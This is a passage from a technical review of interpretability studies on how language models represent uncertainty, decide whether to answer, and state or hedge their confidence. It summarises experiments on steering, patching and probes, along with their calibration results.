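Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model by amplifying these features. With the unknown-entity feature amplified, the model declined nearly every question about unknown entities, and it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. With the known-entity feature amplified, it invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player it had previously said it had no information about. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so the chat model probably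 learned to decline by reusing a distinction the base model already represented.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and they attend more to the names of known entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", steering with the known-entity feature moved the logits only slightly towards "Yes". The features had much more influence on whether the model answered than on its reports of its own knowledge.

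A 2025 Anthropic study, published on the company's research site Transformer Circuits Thread, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing which features activated or inhibited others as the model processed a question. The name Michael Batkin is invented or at least obscure, and when asked which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drove this response. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate this group, so Claude declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

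The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave a one-word reply such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude in their Transformer Circuits Thread study that they found only part of the mechanism.

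A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers substantially inhibited them, Claude declined to answer. The familiar name probably suppressed the default refusal even though Claude couldn't recall a paper. A model that relied on this signal for its hedges would hedge too little on obscure facts about famous people.

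Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors directly. They took questions that the chat version of Gemma 2B had tried to answer and recorded its features just before each answer began. One feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation" and on reports of shootings "for reasons unknown". Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking the language of uncertainty with the model's own errors, but the language involved describes missing information rather than a degree of probability such as "likely".

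### Whether the model uses these signals

Steering in the known-entity experiments pushed a feature far beyond its usual values. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and got a similar result. The model declined to answer 33 per cent of 400 questions about unknown entities without steering and 79 per cent with it.

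They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, but only at the last token of the name. The model declined 1.5 percentage points more often (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature to the much higher value that steering produces added 12 points. The original method, which also changed the tokens after the name, added 46 points.

In another test, Che and Li paired questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones. The model declined the unknown questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown questions into the known ones reproduced 12 per cent of this difference, or about 3 points, which they couldn't distinguish from zero with only 148 pairs. Copying the known-entity feature's values did no better, though the intervals for both features allow for a modest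 effect.

A difference-in-means direction for unknown minus known entities gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from unknown questions into known ones reproduced 89 per cent of the natural difference, but the reverse swap removed only 7 per cent of it. In Gemma, the figures were 27 and 61 per cent. The Llama direction is therefore nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model can also decline without it, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information. These results suggest that familiarity matters and that a single SAE feature captures only a small part of it.

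A signal can also lose out to competing signals. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models questions that had no answer or lacked the information needed to answer them, mixed with answerable ones. Before the model wrote anything, they measured

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

where the first term is the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer and the second is the highest logit of any token that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases. It was lower for unanswerable questions in every model, yet on average it was still positive for 27 per cent of them.

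Nguyen and colleagues then trained an adjustable gate for every attention head and MLP layer to find which ones mattered, typically about 5 per cent of them. Those that favoured answering tended to act earlier. Those that favoured declining mostly acted in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to overturn the earlier lean towards answering. These roles are not clear-cut. Removing the components that favoured answering switched far more of the models' decisions from declining to answering than the other way, and it also made $\Delta$ worse at separating the two kinds of question.

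A small classifier given the contributions of these components separately had an average AUROC of 0.864, against 0.782 for $\Delta$. It also judged answerability correctly 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of $\Delta$. Part of this gain in accuracy may come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned on labelled questions for the classifier but left at zero for $\Delta$. The higher AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it shows that adding the contributions into one number loses information about whether a question has an answer. However, the study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are a major reason to hedge.

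### Separating uncertainty from error

Because a model can be unsure of a correct answer or sure of a wrong one, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate features for uncertainty and correctness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They took about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and used half to find features and half to check the results. For each question they recorded whether the model's preferred answer was correct and the entropy $H$ of its probabilities over the four answer letters. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, with letters in place of clusters.

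They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the middle half. This gives four groups:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | confident and correct | confident and incorrect |
| High entropy | uncertain and correct | uncertain and incorrect |

To find uncertainty features, the paper compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. To find incorrectness features, it compared confident incorrect answers with confident correct ones. A feature qualified if it was significantly more active on the uncertain or incorrect answers than on the confident correct ones ($p < 0.05$). Features that passed both tests are mixed (the paper calls them "confounded"). Answers that were both uncertain and incorrect were not used to select features.

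| Features | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 |

Patel and colleagues then suppressed features by setting their activations to zero at the last token of the question. They tested up to five features per layer from each category. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.21 percentage points, and the largest drop from suppressing one in Gemma was 8.70 points. Suppressing incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, 68 per cent of them made practically no difference, and the average change was −0.03 points.

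For the mixed features, they first suppressed each one separately and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. In Llama, 55 of the 102 passed. Suppressing all 55 together on the held-out questions raised accuracy from 61.91 to 63.01 per cent and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing a random set of features that had gone through the same filter left both figures almost unchanged. In Gemma, suppressing 39 mixed features raised accuracy from 67.65 to 67.85 per cent and cut entropy from 0.529 to 0.278.

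Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential, incorrectness features are inert and mixed features are harmful. The filter makes these roles look more distinct than they are. When the researchers selected every mixed feature that lowered entropy, regardless of its effect on accuracy, suppressing them reduced accuracy by 10.78 points. Of the 160 uncertainty features they tested in Llama, 63 passed the filter, and suppressing those together reduced entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. The mixed and uncertainty categories therefore each contain some features that are important for accuracy and others that can be suppressed with little effect on it.

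The categories also depend on the threshold. When Patel and colleagues split all the questions at the median entropy, 90.2 per cent of Llama's mixed features stayed in their category, but only 38.7 per cent of the uncertainty features and 7.5 per cent of the incorrectness features did. Most of the incorrectness features became mixed. A feature that fails one of the two tests may still respond to the property that test measures, but too weakly to be detected, and a larger sample can reveal the response. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the features probably qualified by chance, and those would be expected to look inert.

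The large drop in entropy almost certainly makes the model's confidence less accurate, so suppressing these features would not help someone who wants the model to hedge when it should. The total probability of all answers other than the most probable one is at most $H / (2 \ln 2)$. After suppression, the average entropy is 0.205, so this total is at most 15 per cent on average and the most probable answer gets at least 85 per cent. Only 63 per cent of those answers are correct, so the model is overconfident by at least 22 percentage points. Before suppression, the average entropy was 0.824, which limited average confidence to about 76 per cent, so the model was overconfident by at most 14 points.

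Reading these features may be more useful. A classifier using three mixed features from layer 18 of Llama predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the answer letters did slightly better, at 0.805, but requires running the whole model. When Llama answered only the 53 per cent of questions that the classifier rated highest, its accuracy reached 81 per cent.

Patel and colleagues compare this with giving Llama a fifth option, "I don't know". The main problem with the option was that Llama seldom chose it. Llama answered 91 per cent of the questions and got 64 per cent of those right. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from how many questions the model skips. The classifier's accuracy was 66 per cent, about two points higher, at a similar share of questions answered (90 per cent).

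### Shared circuits for answering and for estimating confidence

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer to a question, in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. To estimate it, they sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations at the end of the question to predict the share of correct answers.

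They then tested whether the parts of the model that produce the answer also determine the probe's estimate. They erased the name in a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" and restored the model's original activations at one place at a time. If the same parts determine both, restoring a place that recovers half of the correct answer's probability should also recover half of the probe's confidence. This rule usually explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the answer's probability. They also removed whole attention or MLP layers. The layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe as well, but the fit was weaker, typically explaining 33 per cent of the variation.

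Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same parts of the model largely handle both tasks. Uncertainty and error could still have separate features, because one layer can contain thousands of them. The experiments also measure uncertainty differently. Teplica and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether answers were correct, so its measure of uncertainty is already an estimate of error, whereas Patel and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy and kept it separate from correctness.

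The restoration experiment also had to leave out questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5 per cent or less, because there was no correct answer to restore. This excluded confident errors, where the two signals should differ most. In one such error, the probe seemed to follow the same route through the model as the wrong answer. In the layer experiment, removing an early or late MLP layer can damage the model's language in general. Accuracy and the probe's output may then change together even if they share nothing specific to the question.

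None of these studies used hedging words to select features or neurons. Patel and colleagues selected theirs by entropy and correctness, and the model answered only with a letter from A to D, so it could not write "probably". Some of their uncertainty features might promote hedges, but the features might equally well track hard subjects or unusual wording.

For Gemma 2 9B, Patel and colleagues used dictionaries with 16,384 features per layer, the same size as the one containing the layer 24 feature for "often". As an easy first check, a researcher could look up whether that feature, or any that promotes "likely" or "perhaps", is among their 12,478. If none is, that may just be because a feature for choosing an adverb isn't relevant when the next token is a letter. A better test would let the model answer in sentences and measure, at the token before each hedge, whether the features that track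 its errors are also active.

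## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

A user can't see these internal signals but can ask the model how sure it is of an answer. The model's reply may draw on an assessment of the answer, or it may mostly repeat the kind of number people give when asked this question.

### Asking for a confidence score

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested ways of asking five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for their confidence. All five had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer and can make a model's token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. The researchers asked for one guess with the probability that it was correct, several guesses with a probability for each, or a guess with a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain". They converted each phrase into a number using either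 a survey of how people interpret such phrases or the model's accuracy on other questions where it had chosen the same phrase.

The table gives GPT-4's calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Source of the confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
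| Stated number, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated numbers, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, with values from people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, with values fitted to accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Stated numbers were better calibrated than agreement among samples, and asking for four guesses helped on the two harder datasets. But stated numbers weren't always better at identifying errors. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is on its most confident answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on TriviaQA with sampling and 0.937 with one stated number. On SciQ the scores were 0.820 and 0.843. The difference was large only on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 scored 0.462 with sampling and 0.622 with one stated number.

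Phrases gave a similar result. On SciQ, fitting the phrases' values to accuracy cut the calibration error from 0.148 to 0.028 but left the other measure almost unchanged (0.835 and 0.828). GPT-4's phrases tracked accuracy, but on a different scale from the one people use.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), simple probes recovered well-calibrated confidence from the activations of a forecasting model whose stated probabilities were overconfident. Explaining this discrepancy requires tracing how the model computes the number it states.

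### Stored in advance or computed on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, studies how Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers, arrives at the confidence it states. Gemma first answered trivia questions. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked for one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent), without any reasoning. Every rating begins with a different token, so the researchers could read Gemma's rating from the logits at the last token of the prompt, a colon after the word "Confidence". The ratings were reasonably informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

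The researchers compared two hypotheses. Gemma might compute its confidence only on request, by attending from the final colon back to the question and answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The request for a rating comes after the newline that directly follows the answer, so any confidence signal at that newline must have formed before the request. The signal could still depend on a hint that some kind of review is coming, because the prompt begins by stating that an answer Gemma gave earlier will follow.

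To get a steering direction, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations on 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction doesn't simply separate right from wrong. Adding it at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at an earlier colon in the instructions.

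The researchers had GPT-4o mini check the answers for hedges such as "maybe", which the direction might have picked up if they appeared in the low-rated answers. It found none, and most answers were only a few tokens long, so the direction at the newline reflects something other than hedges in the text. The check is less helpful at the final colon, where Gemma is about to write a phrase such as "Highly likely", because a direction there could change the rating just by raising the logit of "Highly". However, the researchers found the same pattern when they asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead.

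They then used patching to test whether the newline's activations are enough to produce a high rating. When they replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages from other trials, high ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the newline alone, at layer 25, recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the model generates the rating from that position.

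To test whether the newline is necessary, they "noised" it, replacing its activations with an average over high- and low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. Noising the final colon disrupted them from about layer 30, and noising the token after the newline had no effect.

In the swap experiment, the researchers inserted the newline activations from one trial into another. Activations from any other trial could disturb the model, so they compared the effects of activations from high-rated and low-rated answers on the same trials. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the confidence rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between trials with similar ratings. The newline activations therefore carry something that affects confidence in an unrelated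 answer. This may be an estimate of correctness, but a signal that the question concerned an obscure person, like the unknown-entity features described earlier, could have the same effect.

The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how the information travels. When they stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, about 10 per cent of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked its attention to the token after the newline. The model therefore doesn't form the rating at the colon by attending directly to the answer. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline also made no difference, probably because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them can pass the information along.

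They repeated the test with a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21 per cent of the digits, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20 per cent, at layers 22 to 28. This order of layers is consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

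These experiments don't rule out that the model computes some of its confidence only when asked for it. The instruction tokens in the longer prompt can also attend to the question and answer, so part of the assessment could happen there, after the request. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70 per cent of the ratings changed, compared with 40 per cent when they let only the newline attend to it. The newline is an important relay, but a good deal of information takes other routes. The researchers describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

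The newline also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in a reasoning model. In the reasoning model, however, averaging the newline's activations had no effect because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### What the rating contains besides token probabilities

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested whether Gemma's stated confidence just reflects how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. The paper summarised the tokens' log-probabilities in six ways, including their mean, their minimum and the value for the first token. Together, the six summaries explained 10 per cent of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the newline explained a further 38 per cent at the best layer.

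Experiments at the colon just before the answer provide more evidence. Gemma computes the first token of its answer there, so changing the activations at the colon should affect the confidence rating if the rating comes straight from the answer's probability. Steering, patching and noising them all had no effect. The researchers conclude that the rating reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

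The comparison of variances favours the activations, because a regression on thousands of numbers can pick up far more than a regression on six summaries. The extra information also isn't necessarily about accuracy, since the mean log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Some of what goes into a rating probably has little to do with whether the answer is correct. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with those from a run in which the instructions came before the question, even though the questions and answers were the same.

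### Why stated confidence is too high

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise the confidence it states. They studied two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99.

Finding the responsible parts requires a quantity that varies smoothly with the activations, and a written number doesn't. They used a difference between logits at the last token of the prompt:

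$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z(c) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L_0} z(c)$$

Here $z(c)$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, $H$ contains six high numbers from 70 to 99, and $L_0$ contains six low ones from 0 to 30. A large $L$ means the model favours a high number. Using a difference also helps avoid mistaking an intervention that merely damages the model, lowering all the logits together, for one that lowers its stated confidence.

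For every wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a second prompt that replaced only the model's answer with the true one. The resulting change in $L$ correlated well with the change in the stated number (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama). Confidence rose in some cases and fell sharply in others, and they used only the cases with a sharp fall to search for the circuit. In Qwen, on the PopQA question set, $L$ fell by an average of 7.07, which divides the odds of a typical high number against a typical low one by more than 1,000.

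They treated the model as a network in which each attention head or MLP layer can send information to later ones. To estimate how much each connection contributes to $L$, they multiplied the change in the sender's output between the two prompts by the sensitivity of $L$ to the receiver's input. They averaged this sensitivity over five steps between the prompts, since a single measurement can miss a component that is already fully active.

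Keeping only 3,000 of the network's connections, fewer than 0.6 per cent, reproduced more than 85 per cent of the difference between the prompts. Removing the same 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of $L$. In Qwen, which has 36 layers, the main components were MLP layers from layer 24 onwards. In Llama, which has 28, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several later MLP layers. Many of the top ten components were the same on all three sets of questions.

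How the cases were selected limits what this circuit can explain. The same search on wrong answers for which the truth raised confidence found ten main components, none of them in common with the first ten. Tests with other replacement answers showed that the circuit responds to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The circuit seems to raise a model's confidence in an answer because the answer is its own, while other components respond when the true answer is more convincing.

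Teplica and colleagues found that largely the same parts of a model determine its answer and a probe's estimate of whether it knows the answer. In Qwen, however, the confidence circuit shares only about three of its ten main components with the circuit for retrieving the fact. The two results are compatible if the model estimates what it knows alongside the answer, then uses partly different components to state its confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a related finding by Miao and Ungar, who reported that the directions for calibration and stated confidence are orthogonal, so moving the activations along one doesn't change their position along the other.

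### Does the correction separate right answers from wrong ones?

Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the ten main components at the last token of the prompt. In one version, they subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the average difference between the original and the swapped prompts. In the other, mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average over swapped prompts. They applied the same change to every answer, right or wrong. The results on PopQA look impressive if one considers only the ECE:

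| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering, α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama, steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

A model that stated its average accuracy after every answer would also have an ECE of zero. AUROC would detect such a model, but the paper doesn't report AUROC. It includes reliability curves, which plot accuracy against stated confidence. For Llama, the interventions bring these curves much closer to the ideal diagonal, but a curve can look good even if nearly all the answers are in one confidence bin.

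The Brier score can help, because it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the answers in each bin $b$ have the same confidence $p_b$, and $w_b$ is the bin's share of the answers and $a_b$ its accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b w_b\,(p_b - a_b)^2 + \sum_b w_b\,a_b(1 - a_b)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second is small when the answers in most bins are almost all right or almost all wrong, and largest when every bin has the same accuracy.

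In Llama, increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration improved, the higher Brier score means that the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama would also get a Brier score of about 0.161 by always stating 20 per cent confidence if 20 per cent of its answers were right. The best ECE in the table, 0.018, comes with the same Brier score, so it seems to result mostly from lowering every score to about the average accuracy.

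Qwen's result is somewhat better. At $\alpha = 0.8$, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.170, as they would be if it gave every answer zero confidence and 17 per cent were right. At that accuracy, giving every answer 17 per cent confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.141. Steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ produced a lower score, 0.130, so the confidence scores still contain some information about which answers are right. The published figures don't show whether they contain more than before the intervention.

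The gains were smaller on MMLU. Llama's ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.074, but its Brier score was still 0.242, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50 per cent.

A standard correction called Platt scaling also shows that a low ECE is weak evidence that scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It passes every score through the same S-shaped curve, which a researcher fits to answers already marked right or wrong. Because the curve always rises, it keeps the answers in the same order, yet on PopQA it lowered Llama's ECE to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods. They present their own drop in ECE as further evidence that the circuit raises stated confidence, which doesn't require the scores to separate right from wrong.

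To improve the separation, an intervention has to treat different answers differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and say "yes" or "no" to whether it was confident. It said "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time. They trained a linear probe on activations from layer 18, after the model had written its answer, to estimate the probability $p$ that a confident answer was wrong. If $p$ was at least 0.5, they multiplied the output of each attention head in the next four layers by

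$$1 + (g - 1)\,p$$

where $g$ is a number learned for that head. With $g = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, the head keeps 28 per cent of its output. If $p$ was below 0.5, they changed nothing.

The intervention changed 82 per cent of the "yes" replies for wrong answers to "no", but also 11 per cent of those for right answers. With the probability of "yes" as the confidence score, AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903 and ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.117. Unlike most of the improvement in Llama, this gain reflects better separation of right and wrong answers. On Gemma 3 4B, AUROC rose less, from 0.768 to 0.817.

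Much of this result is due to the probe, which Li and colleagues trained on thousands of problems with known solutions. They tested it on problems from the same collection, so it may do worse on others. Someone who wanted only a confidence score could use the probe's output directly. The result still shows that Qwen's activations contained good evidence about its errors before it said "yes", and that this evidence had little effect on its reply.

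### Confidence and the decision to decline

A model's confidence could also affect what it does when nobody asks it to state a number. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers each. They first recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer, then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 57 per cent of the questions, mostly those where this probability had been low. The probability was a much better predictor of whether it would decline than the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

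To test whether confidence causes a model's choice to answer or decline, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. Without steering, Gemma declined 28 per cent of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent (averaged over layers 30 to 40).

The way they built the steering direction complicates the interpretation. They contrasted questions with large and small values of

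$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{decline}}$$

where $C_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $C_{\text{decline}}$ is the probability of the fifth option. The direction therefore contains Gemma's preference for declining as well as its confidence in an answer. Pushing along it could make Gemma pick the fifth option less often even if confidence played no part.

Kumaran and colleagues also estimated that 67 per cent of the steering effect came from shifting probability from the fifth option to the real answers, and 26 per cent from a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it declined to answer exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. A shift in $m$ is therefore nearly the same as a change in the decision, and we should expect it to explain most of the effect.

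Going from the strongest low-confidence push to the strongest high-confidence one raised the share of questions Gemma answered rather than declined from 33.5 to 93 per cent, while accuracy on those answers fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. As a share of all questions, correct answers rose from about 20 to 50 per cent and wrong ones from about 14 to 43 per cent. Roughly half of the additional answers were right, compared with a quarter expected from guessing, so Gemma had been declining many questions that it had a fair chance of answering correctly.

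In another experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a set threshold. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, though Gemma did so reliably only after the researchers reworded the prompt. But the models didn't follow the instruction exactly. GPT-4o should have answered whenever its confidence was above the threshold, yet at a confidence of 80 per cent it still declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46 per cent.

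The study also links stated confidence to declining to answer. After the first round, every model rated its answers on the same ten-point scale of phrases that Gemma had used for the trivia questions. The ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at identifying errors and correlated with them at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet they helped to predict which questions each model would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. In Gemma, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer could predict both measures, and neither measure explained most of what the probe could predict about the other. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something that influences a model's decision to answer and that its answer probabilities miss.

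## The direction that controls how much an answer hedges

Models state their confidence as a number only when asked, so users otherwise have to judge how sure a model is from its wording. Ji and colleagues, mainly at Meta, found a direction in the activations of several chat models that controls how much their answers hedge. They then used it to make models hedge when their answers to the same question vary a lot between attempts.

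### Scoring the doubt in an answer

In symbols, the listener-based definition of expressed uncertainty from Ji and colleagues, for a claim $P$ made by an utterance $U$ in context $C$, is

$$VU(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

Llama 3.1 70B took the place of the listener. It rated how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and expressed uncertainty is one minus that rating. A question's score is the average over several sampled answers. The judge's instructions include four sample answers about the episode in which a television character becomes a profiler (shortened here):

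| Answer | Decisiveness | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| I think it's season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| I'm not really sure, but it may be episode 2 of season 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| It's the first or second episode of season 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| I don't know which episode you mean | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The scale covers both hedging and declining to answer. An answer that avoids the question gets the highest uncertainty score, while one with two hedges gets 0.4.

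### Finding the direction

The researchers gave questions to the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The questions came from three collections: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions with answers in Wikipedia) and PopQA (questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure). The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and told the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain. For each layer $l$, they then computed

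$$\hat r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{x \in D_u} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} h^{(l)}(x), \qquad r^{(l)} = \frac{\hat r^{(l)}}{\lVert \hat r^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Here $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of question $x$, $D_u$ contains the questions with the most doubtful answers, and $D_c$ contains those with the most confident ones.

When Ji and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers on. The directions from the three collections were also very similar in those layers. The researchers therefore used the layers from about the middle of each model to its last layer (15 to 31 in Llama and Mistral, 16 to 27 in Qwen).

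To steer a model, the researchers added $\alpha r^{(l)}$ to the activations of every token in these layers. In all three models and on all three collections, a positive $\alpha$ made answers more hedged and a negative one made them less so. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two collections. Qwen was much less sensitive than the other models. The researchers attribute this to its longer activations, which change proportionally less when a vector of length one is added.

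### Where wording and semantic entropy disagree

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. A model that hedged faithfully would express more uncertainty when its semantic entropy was higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA.

Ji and colleagues worry about cases where a model answers without hedging even though its samples disagree (high entropy). Many of these answers are hallucinations, which the model made up. The opposite mismatch, low entropy with high expressed uncertainty, is often harmless. For example, when asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, Llama said in all ten samples that it didn't know, so the entropy was zero. Llama consistently declined to answer 31 per cent of PopQA questions but only 1.4 per cent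 of TriviaQA questions, which probably explains much of the low correlation on PopQA.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. The hedges that the models added unprompted separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Ji and colleagues tested whether wording helps to detect hallucinations by training a simple classifier on semantic entropy and expressed uncertainty together. The table shows the AUROC with entropy alone and with both:

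| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.792 → 0.797 | 0.715 → 0.730 | 0.722 → 0.747 |
| NQ-Open | 0.653 → 0.660 | 0.645 → 0.690 | 0.567 → 0.624 |
| PopQA | 0.712 → 0.757 | 0.660 → 0.738 | 0.534 → 0.754 |

For Llama on TriviaQA, the gain was only half a percentage point, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 80.8 per cent. The largest gain was for Qwen on PopQA, where expressed uncertainty alone did as well as the combination.

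The gain was largest on PopQA for all three models, which is also where they declined to answer most often. On a quarter of PopQA questions, Llama's most likely response was to decline, but at least one of its other samples attempted an answer. These questions tend to have high entropy, so entropy alone would flag them as hallucinations, even though declining to answer doesn't count as one. Part of the gain probably comes from recognising when a model is about to decline, which is easier than spotting a wrong answer.

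### Steering the wording to match

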